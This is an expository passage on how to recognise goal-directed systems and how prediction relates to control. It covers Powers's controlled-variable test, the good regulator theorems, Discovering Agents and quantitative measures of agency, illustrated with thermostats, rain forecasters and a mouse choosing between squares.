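A strict requirement that a system be retargetable would exclude trees as well as the marble in a bowl. The bowl has no dial like a thermostat's, but Flint ranks even a tree as only an intermediate case, because changing the shape of a grown tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once. A looser requirement gives odd results. A tree would be easy to retarget as a single fertilized cell, when a tiny change to its DNA would reach all later cells, but hard to retarget once grown. A river can also be fairly easy to retarget, since a short trench near the watershed may send a stream to a different sea. Retargetability matters a great deal to an operator who wants to change a machine's target, but a system can steer very well without it. A thermostat with its dial welded at 20 is hard to retarget but keeps the room just as warm.

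A more promising difference is where the correction gets its energy. When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the push supplies the energy that brings it back. When a draught cools a house, the energy that warms it again comes from fuel burned in the furnace, and the thermometer's signal only determines how much fuel is burned. Rivers also have a constant supply of energy, because the sun lifts water into the hills, but no signal about the sea regulates how the water comes down.

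Plants pass this test. When light falls on one side of a grass seedling, a growth hormone moves to the shaded side, which grows faster and bends the shoot toward the light. The energy for this growth comes from food stored in the seed or made earlier in the leaves. Charles Darwin and his son Francis showed that the light signal is separate from this energy by putting small opaque caps on the tips of seedlings. The seedlings kept growing but no longer bent toward the light.

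The Darwins' experiment with caps suggests a fair way to decide what counts as a signal. A path by which a variable affects the correction carries a signal if someone can block it while the power supply keeps working. Cutting a thermostat's wire meets this condition but shattering a bowl does not, so the criterion excludes the marble in the bowl. It still includes some systems that hardly anyone would call purposeful, such as Black's telephone amplifiers, and it doesn't determine which outcome a system is steering toward.

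### Powers's test for the controlled variable

As with the two men searching the same drawers, behaviour often fits more than one goal until someone changes the circumstances. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) uses such changes as a method for identifying a system's controlled variable.

The tester guesses which variable the system controls, disturbs that variable, and compares the actual effect with the effect expected if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the two effects are about equal, the guess was wrong, and the tester tries another variable. If the actual effect is much smaller, the tester keeps the guess and blocks the system's view of the variable to check that the system senses it.

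Suppose a tester guesses that the heating in a house controls the temperature in the middle of the room. With the room at 18 degrees, the tester opens a window. The room cools by only half a degree, instead of the 5 it would lose if the heating did not respond, which fits the guess. The tester then closes the window and holds a candle near the thermometer, keeping it 5 degrees warmer than the room while hardly warming the room itself. If the heating controlled the room's temperature, the room would stay near 18 degrees, but it cools to 13.5, while the thermometer's reading rises only to 18.5. The tester now guesses that the heating controls the reading, because the reading resisted both disturbances. When the tester disconnects the thermometer from the heater, this resistance disappears.

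A marble would pass the early part of this test, since a push moves it less than the same push would on a flat table, but it would fail at the end because it has no sensor to block.

For systems that vary all the time, Powers replaces the single comparison with a statistical one. The expected variance, V_exp, is the variance that a variable would have if the system's outputs and the disturbances affected it independently. V_obs is the variance that the tester observes. The stability factor is

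S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs).

If nothing controls the variable, the variances are about equal and S is near 0. S is negative if the system's behaviour steadies the variable and positive if it makes the variable less steady. For example, suppose the output and the disturbance each have a standard deviation of 10 units, so their variances add to 200. If the variable's observed standard deviation is 2, its variance is 4, and S is 1 − √50, or about −6.

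### Six experiments with a control stick

Powers tested these ideas on practised volunteers, who each sat at a screen with a control stick. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position by adding the stick's position to a slowly changing random number. The volunteers could detect this disturbance only through the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute. Powers had first used regular waves as disturbances, but switched to random ones after a critic suggested that people were memorizing the waves.

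In the simplest experiment, the volunteers kept the cursor level with the middle row of dots. It strayed by only about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30, more than three times that of the thermostat in the heated room. The volunteers then did equally well at holding the cursor at another height they chose themselves. The apparatus was the same, so the reference value must have come from the person.

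The target didn't have to be a fixed position. Powers asked volunteers to move the cursor in a slow, regular rhythm. Without the disturbance, the stick and the cursor moved in the same rhythm. When the disturbance came on, the stick moved irregularly, but the cursor kept its rhythm. Someone who watched only the person's hand would not have seen that the person was still maintaining the rhythm.

Powers then altered how the stick affected the cursor, so that the same movement had a larger effect in some positions than in others. Most people noticed nothing, and the cursor stayed as steady as before. But the relation between the disturbance and their hand movements changed to follow the inverse of the rule Powers had programmed. A psychologist who plotted the hand movements against the disturbance, hoping to find a law of human behaviour, would have found a property of the program. In a more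 extreme version, the feedback became positive near the middle of the screen. Some people complained that the stick was broken, but they learned to jump across the unstable region and control the cursor on either side of it.

The last two experiments come closest to the practical problem of finding an unknown goal. Four cursors moved side by side, each with its own disturbance. The stick affected all four equally, but it pushed two up and two down. Each volunteer chose one cursor and held it steady. For that cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9. For the others, it ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the volunteer lost control of it, but covering any of the others made no difference.

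Finally, Powers asked people to hold constant some other aspect of the display, without saying which. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. Then they found they could keep two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 quantities that a person could control with one stick, though only one at a time. The screen and the stick were the same in every case, so only the person could have determined which quantity stayed constant.

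The correlations from these experiments show how passive observation can miss a person's goal. The movements of the stick usually had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance, which people couldn't see, and below 0.1 with the cursor, which was their only source of information about the disturbance. A standard statistical analysis would have discarded the cursor as irrelevant because people controlled it so well.

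### Testing a rain forecaster

Powers also describes systems whose outputs have no effect on their inputs, so the loop gain is zero. Powers doubted that any organism is normally in this position, but a program that forecasts rain usually is. Suppose the program predicts each day's reading at a rain gauge, and a tester secretly pours an extra 5 millimetres into the gauge every day. If the program controlled the reading, the reading would rise by less than 5 millimetres. It rises by the full 5, so the tester rejects the guess that the program controls the reading.

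The tester might next guess that the program controls its own forecast error. If the rain is otherwise steady and the program corrects its forecast by half of each day's error, the extra water causes an error of 5 millimetres on the first day, 2.5 on the second and 1.25 on the third. Without correction, the error would stay at 5. If the tester hides the gauge from the program, the correction stops. So by Powers's procedure the forecast error is a controlled variable, though it wouldn't be for a program that never updates.

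The other criteria can also make a predictor look goal-directed, as long as accuracy counts as an end. An earlier weather front affects both the rain and the forecast, and the forecast is correct when the two match, so the forecast is directively correlated with the rain if the outcome is accuracy. If someone overwrites the estimate of a program that keeps updating, the estimate returns toward the measurements, as Flint's definition requires.

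Powers's test has the advantage of identifying the controlled variable. Someone deciding whether to trust the forecasting program can see that it keeps its error near zero and doesn't affect the rain. One could also exclude any variable that the system can correct just by revising its own estimate. The forecasting program would then have no controlled variable, provided that its forecasts don't affect the weather.

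A negative result covers only the variables that someone thought to disturb. A tester who examines the four cursors one at a time could miss that a volunteer is keeping two of them level with each other. If the disturbances are equally large, S comes to about −0.7 for each of those two, which is within the range that Powers found for uncontrolled cursors in short runs, so the tester would conclude that the volunteer controlled nothing. Similarly, a forecasting program might have no effect on the rain but hold steady the number of people who consult it, by predicting more storms whenever visits fell. A tester would have to disturb the number of visits to discover this.

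## What control requires of prediction

A program can forecast rain without controlling it, but it is less obvious whether a system can control something without predicting it. A thermostat seems to, since it contains no forecast of the weather. Yet Conant and Ashby (1970) titled a famous paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and researchers at Google DeepMind have recently proved theorems with similar conclusions. If the title is right, anyone who builds a good controller also builds a predictor. This wouldn't imply that every good predictor is also a controller, the claim that matters more to someone who wants a forecasting program to remain a tool.

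### Uncertainty in bits

Several of these theorems measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If a variable *X* takes the value *x* with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. A coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time has only about 0.5 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right. The *mutual information* between two variables, I(X;C), is the average amount by which learning one of them reduces the entropy of the other. A thermometer stuck at 18 carries no information about the room.

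Reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal but isn't sufficient, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) acknowledges. A controller that lowers the entropy of a variable confines it to fewer values, but they may be the wrong ones. If a heater held a room at exactly 45 degrees, the temperature would have zero entropy even if the target were different.

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, proposed the *law of requisite variety*. In the version on Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* page, a regulator needs adequate variety of its own to confine a system's fluctuations. Suppose the temperature outside is equally likely to be 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 degrees, and a heater can add either 0 or 12. Even if the heater always makes the best choice, the room will vary among three temperatures: 12, 16 and 20. In bits,

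H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response),

which here is 2.58 − 1, or 1.58 bits. This holds when different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, as they do with this heater. A heater with six settings could keep the room at one temperature, but only if it had some way to match the setting to the weather.

### How much a sensor can contribute

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what a controller can do with such information:

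ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy a closed-loop controller removes from the system in one action. ΔH_open is the most an open-loop controller could remove, and I(X;C) is the information the controller's sensor provides about the system's state. Each bit of information from the sensor therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of entropy.

Their simplest example is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can leave alone or flip. A blind controller removes no entropy, because the bit is just as random whichever action it takes. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the bit only when it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0 and the controller has removed 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the same rule leaves the bit at 0 in 89 per cent of cases. About 0.5 bits of entropy remain, so the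 controller has removed about 0.5 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor carries. A sensor that is always wrong also carries a full bit of information, and a controller using the same rule would remove all the entropy by leaving the bit at 1 every time.

If the controller could also reset the bit to 0, it wouldn't need a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller needs information only because leaving the bit alone and flipping it both keep different states different. A bowl acts on a marble much as a reset acts on a bit, bringing many starting positions to the same place without any signal. Heating is more like flipping. Where T = O + u, a fixed amount of heating shifts every temperature equally and removes no entropy, so all the entropy a thermostat removes depends on its sensor.

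Some systems are harder to control because every available action makes them less predictable. If small errors double at each step, a controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system of this general type. A feedback controller held it near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

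The longer paper also defines the open-loop term more exactly, as the most uncertainty a blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, which may be more than it removes from the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One action moves it from cup 2 to cup 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The other moves it from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4. Either action, taken blindly, removes half a bit. But a one-bit sensor that shows whether the ball is in the first two cups or the last two lets the controller put it in cup 1 every time, which removes 2 bits. The open-loop term and the sensor's one bit add up to 2 only because the first action would remove a full bit if the ball were equally likely to be in cup 1 or cup 2 and never in the others.

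Suppose a room's temperature is typically 2 degrees from its target, and the thermometer's errors are just as large. A controller that corrects by the full reading replaces the room's error with the thermometer's and gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd show that, for normally distributed errors, the controller reaches the limit if it multiplies the reading by P/(P + N), where *P* is the variance of the room's error and *N* is the variance of the thermometer's. Here that fraction is one half, and the typical error falls from 2 degrees to 1.4. A Kalman filter would use the same fraction to estimate the temperature. So the best controller in this case acts on the best estimate of the room's present state, but it needs no forecast.

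### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby consider a system in state *S*, a regulator that responds with *R*, and an outcome that *S* and *R* together determine. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator makes its response a function of the system's state.

To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. It isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes less varied by always producing whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. If two responses lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one response for each state.

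Conant and Ashby's theorem is mainly a result about not acting at random. They call the regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states, but the function can be trivial. A controller that can reset a bit to 0 is optimal if it always does so, and this constant response counts as a "model" of the bit. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls this notion of a model "rather silly" and notes that the proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates the result even on their own definition, since they grant that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, though it will be more complex than necessary.

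The theorem also fits thermostats poorly. Conant and Ashby considered control by error, the method a thermostat uses, primitive because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. They gave the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production if its blood cools, but nerves in the skin normally detect the cold first, so the cow produces more heat before its blood cools.

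A heater with its thermometer on the outside wall has the same advantage. With the rule u = 20 − O, it holds the room at exactly 20 degrees, which a thermostat with proportional control can't do, but it can't correct for an open window. A controller that senses causes needs an accurate model of their effects. Feedback can partly replace prediction because it lets a controller work with a much poorer model.

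### Models of disturbances, and models that an observer supplies

Control engineers have a stricter result called the *internal model principle*, from the work of Francis and Wonham in the mid-1970s. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, a controller can perfectly regulate against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

A proportional thermostat never quite reaches its setpoint because it heats only while there is an error. A controller could instead store its last heating level and add half the current error at each step. If it is 0 degrees outside and the target is 20, the warming from the heater goes from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5 degrees, and approaches 20, where the error is zero and the heating stops changing. The stored level is a simple model of a constant disturbance. To fully cancel an outside temperature that rose and fell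 every day, the controller would need a part that could oscillate with the same period.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out four assumptions behind a general version of the principle. First, the environment runs on its own, unaffected by the controller. Second, the controller brings the system to its target from any starting point and keeps it there. Third, once the system is on target, the controller runs open loop, so its internal state no longer depends on what it senses. Fourth, once the system is on target, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify. The third excludes many ordinary controllers, because a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of error has to keep reacting to what it senses.

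Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid these assumptions by changing what counts as a model. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay forever within a given set of good states. They then prove that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it acts and senses.

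Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the furnace is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat turns the furnace on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Once the room is in this range, it is at 19 or 20 whenever the furnace is on and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. After another minute of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer reads 21, the furnace turns off and the belief changes to "20 or 21", which is true. If it reads 20, the furnace stays on and the belief remains "19 or 20", which is also true, although the thermostat's state does not record the exact reading.

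This repairs the theorem so that it covers every regulator that meets a very broad definition, but the models can be almost empty. A doorstop has only one state, which an observer can interpret as a permanent belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses the system's boundary and its goal, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Their theorem can't settle whether a thermostat has a goal, because someone has to assign it one before the theorem applies.

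### Why flexible systems need richer models

A doorstop can have a trivial model because it has only one job. Wentworth shows how a regulator that might be given many different jobs can need a nontrivial model. For example, a scout with only a small notebook might survey a valley in the morning, before learning in the afternoon whether the orders are to find water, hide a wagon or cross the river. If the possible orders are varied enough, the shortest notes that always allow the best decision contain exactly what the morning's observations implied about the probable state of the valley.

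*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system's performance falls only slightly short of the best possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. A *causal model* represents which variables affect which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what will happen if someone intervenes. The reconstructed model is exact if the system's decisions are optimal. When the shortfall in performance, called *regret*, is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

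A rain forecaster can illustrate the method. Suppose a program must predict whether a gauge will be wet or dry tomorrow, given that a cover will keep it dry with probability *q*. The program predicts "wet" when *q* is small and switches to "dry" when *q* reaches 0.375. At that point the two answers must be equally likely to be correct, so the chance of rain, *p*, satisfies (1 − 0.375)*p* = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.8. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole model, including relations among variables that the system can't observe.

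The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. The system must do well under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, such as forcing a variable to a value or shifting it by a fixed amount. It receives information about which change has occurred but can't retrain. Whoever reconstructs the model must know the system's objective, and the best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments.

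The theorem also assumes that the system's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for ordinary forecasting and classification, but not for tasks where an action changes the situation the system faces next. The theorem therefore applies most directly to predictors, despite the word "agents" in the paper's title. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other tasks because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

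Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider systems whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the agent doesn't choose among them at random. It can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any action, let *P* be the true probability that it leads from one given state to another. Someone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

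√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For example, one goal might be that an action succeeds at most 30 times in 50 attempts, and the other that it succeeds more often. A capable agent's choice shows which outcome is more likely, and repeating the test with other thresholds narrows down P, the probability that the action succeeds. If P = 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1 for sequences of 51 subgoals and at most 0.05 for 201.

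Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method for recovering world models from agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models were more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate.

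The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals, but the environment's probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. This helps explain how a thermostat can work without forecasting, since it has one goal and responds only to the present error.

### From a model to control

None of these theorems implies that a system with a model will control anything. The Touchette–Lloyd bound is only an upper limit on how much entropy a controller can remove, and a perfect thermometer in an unheated house removes none from the temperature. Conant and Ashby require a regulator's responses to be a function of the system's states, but a weather station's log meets that condition without regulating the weather.

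In the experiment with 20 states, someone could print the probabilities extracted from an agent as a table of 2,000 numbers. The table would contain nearly everything the agent's behaviour revealed about how its world works, but it wouldn't steer anything. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent using the model to plan.

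Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. Given an approximate causal model and an objective, it is possible to identify decisions with low regret. But someone has to supply the objective, compute the decisions and connect them to something that acts. In a small environment this is easy, because a short standard program can turn the table and a chosen goal into a plan. Prediction and control are therefore separate, but a good predictor can provide most of what a controller needs, and the rest may take only a few lines of code.

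A world model is a poor test of whether a system has goals, since good forecasters and flexible agents should both have one. Its absence would be more informative because, under the 2025 theorem's assumptions, a system couldn't be good at a wide range of long tasks in an environment if its behaviour contained no accurate information about how actions change that environment.

### Choosing what to observe and compute

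Prediction arguably still requires control, though less directly. To acquire a good model, a system has to decide which observations to make and which calculations to run. If it chooses them for their expected effect on its accuracy, it is already selecting outputs for their effects, which is how an agent differs from a tool.

A program can do much more with the same resources if it uses earlier results to choose its next step. Suppose it has to find a whole number between 1 and a million by asking whether the number is larger than some other number. To be sure of finding it, the program needs 20 questions if it can base each one on the previous answers, but 999,999 if it must fix the list in advance. Similarly, a weather program with an hour of computing time may do better by simulating a developing storm in detail than by treating every region equally.

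Sometimes no amount of passive observation can establish what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm, but records of the two don't by themselves show whether the falling needle causes the storm. Pushing the needle down and checking whether a storm follows would. Richens and Everitt note that identifying causal structure generally requires data from interventions or additional assumptions.

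But the system that learns the model needn't be the one that makes these choices. In the 20-state experiment, Richens and colleagues trained their agents on records of randomly chosen actions, and the agents still learned the environment well. That worked because random actions could reach everything in such a small world. In a larger one, random exploration would miss a lot, but scientists could still choose the experiments and give a predictor the results. The scientists would then be the goal-directed part of the process.

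Even when a predictor chooses its own observations, the effects it selects for may be very limited. The number-guessing program acts to reduce its own uncertainty but has no influence on the number. An automatic telescope that points itself at the most informative part of the sky moves a few motors but does not affect the stars. The argument therefore shows that efficient learning often involves some goal-directed choice, but not that the system must try to influence what it predicts. The argument is strongest where the only way to learn is to intervene. For example, a program that designs its own drug trials can find out which of two treatments works better only by getting people to take them.

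## Whether a system would act differently if its outputs had other effects

A system can contain a good model of the world without using it to bring anything about. One way to test whether a system chooses its outputs for their effects is to change the effects and see whether the outputs change. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

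This criterion is closely related to the feedback criterion but concerns a different kind of change. A thermostat corrects for the change in a room's temperature when someone opens a window. Kenton and colleagues consider changes in what the thermostat's output does, such as replacing the furnace with a cooler. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that it shares important aspects with human agency, citing the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow.

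### A mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and *D* is its choice. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. *X* is the side where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

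0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3.

A mouse that chooses right every time may want the cheese, or it may just always turn right. To tell which, an experimenter can change *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, or change *p* to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose. In either case, choosing left now gives the 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch once it has learned about the change.

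Kenton and colleagues call *p* and *q* settings of *mechanism variables*. Every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for *D* is the mouse's decision rule. An ordinary intervention sets a variable on one occasion, as when someone lifts the mouse onto the left square. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, and the mouse can learn of the change before it chooses. In practice, the experimenter would repeat the trial many times after the change and record what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled.

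The discovery procedure first tests which variables affect which others. The experimenter changes one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one changes. Repeating this for every pair shows that the mouse's decision rule responds to the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.

The experimenter then has to find out which of these, its position or the cheese, the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese can't depend on any.

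The last check is whether the mouse changes its choice because the choice has an effect. If someone puts the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice, it has no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves. This check excludes things like a spring, which may stretch less under the same weight in cold weather but would do so whether or not the stretching had any effect. The mouse's choice passes, so the procedure labels *D* a decision and *U* a utility, meaning something the decision serves.

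Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and separate agents don't share a utility.
- Agents choose the best available rule after every intervention.
- If several rules are equally good, an agent chooses among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way that marks a decision.
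- The experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and the agent can learn of it.

Real mice don't always make the best choice, and nobody can impose arbitrary rules on an economy. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions that respond to the available changes, but it may also label other things as decisions.

### Counting the designer and the training

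A finished thermostat fails this test. If a cooler replaces the heater, the thermostat responds to a cold room by running the cooler, which makes the room colder, so it runs the cooler harder. The thermostat passes if its designers count as part of the system.

A slightly better thermostat could pass this test without its designers' help. It might run the machine for a minute, check whether the room got warmer or colder, and reverse its rule if necessary. Powers's volunteers did something similar when they learned to keep the cursor steady with a stick whose effect had changed. Adapting to one such change takes very little knowledge, but adapting well to every local change is much harder because it requires a causal model, according to a theorem by Richens and Everitt that *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates.

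The same procedure applies to a classifier. Suppose a company trains a program on 10,000 photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", then freezes the program and uses it to sort customers' albums. If customers start deleting every picture in the dog album, the frozen program won't change its labels. Repeating the training wouldn't change them either, because the 10,000 training labels don't depend on what customers do. So neither the program nor its training is an agent with respect to the customers' behaviour.

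But if someone swaps the two labels in the training set, training will produce a program that labels dogs as cats, because the training process adapts to how its outputs are scored. In a model that includes the score, the classifier's output would count as a decision and the score as its utility, so even this classifier has a kind of goal, which is to match the labels. If the staff noticed the deletions and relabelled some photographs to reduce them, the company and the classifier together would adapt to the customers as well.

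Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient. But they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and they think that anyone trying to detect goal-directed behaviour should often include that process in their analysis.

An example from Kenton and colleagues shows why this matters for safety. Engineers worried that a content recommender might push people toward extreme views, because such people's clicks are easier to predict. An earlier paper proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. In a diagram of that design, the recommender has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the engineers fit the user model to data on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations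 will change the user model and, through it, the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. Kenton and colleagues add that the proposal was probably meant for another kind of user model, but the diagram alone doesn't show which kind is used.

The choice of variables can also change the result. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If a modeller includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision that serves correctness. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer the decision. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, it labels the blueprint a decision that serves making that kind of thermometer. Each description is reasonable, but someone told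 only that the thermometer was a decision aimed at correct readings might expect it to adjust itself when the temperature scale changed.

*Discovering Agents* therefore accepts that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame, much as Abel and colleagues later argued for agency in general. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. That objection goes too far for the thermostat. A homeowner needs to know whether it will adapt tonight if the heater fails, and someone predicting next year's thermostats needs to know whether its makers would have built it differently. These are separate questions, and both have factual answers.

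Describing the parts of a system separately can also hide a goal. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The critic is optimized only for accuracy and the actor only follows the critic's ratings, so a diagram that shows them as two agents seems to give neither an incentive to influence the world, even though together they pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested describing the pair as one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved that this is a valid simplification for a one-step version, because interventions on the parts correspond to interventions on the whole. A predictor can therefore be part of an agent even if it only predicts. The same boundary problem arises when a person follows a program's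 advice.

### Describing a system by its goal

The causal procedure gives a yes-or-no answer and requires many experiments. Another approach is to measure how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. This approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes what he called the *intentional stance* predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whereas someone who takes the *physical stance* uses its composition and the laws of physics. In Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict it.

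Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. They begin with equal odds on the two and apply Bayes' rule, so that

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + B),

where *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and *B* is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

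A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A program that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that could sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that describing a thermostat as "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as describing it as "keep the temperature near the setting".

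The method was tested on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method put the odds at more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because a device would have been unlikely to reach such an inaccessible balloon at all. Random movement was hard to predict on either assumption, and the method gave an 8 per cent chance that it came from an agent.

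Kenton and colleagues point out that this method is based only on what a system actually does. It may therefore classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, since "it wants to reduce the flow" fits the rock's behaviour perfectly. They also note that if a system makes only one choice between two options, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of what it did.

### A goal the system cannot affect

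MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that shares Dennett's starting point but also uses a causal model. MacDermott was also an author of *Discovering Agents*. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a system with a policy π that makes one decision *D* among *n* options after observing *S*, the formula is

MEG(π) = max E[log π*(D | S) − log(1/n)].

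The average E is over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural. The maximum is over a set of model policies π*, which contains the most random policy for each achievable level of success at the proposed goal. The formula therefore compares the best prediction that assumes the goal with a prediction that treats every option as equally likely. If the system makes several decisions, the formula adds up their terms.

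Suppose a mouse sees that the cheese is on the left or the right and walks toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Predicting each direction with probability one half gives log 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always missing it is as unlikely by chance as always getting it.

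MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese, every policy is equally successful. The most random policy with that level of success chooses each option with equal probability, so the two predictions in the formula are identical and MEG is 0.

The measure of behaviour includes a condition about influence because computing the set of model policies requires knowing what would happen if the system acted otherwise. Recordings of what the system did aren't enough to show this, so it has to come from a causal model or from running other policies in the same environment.

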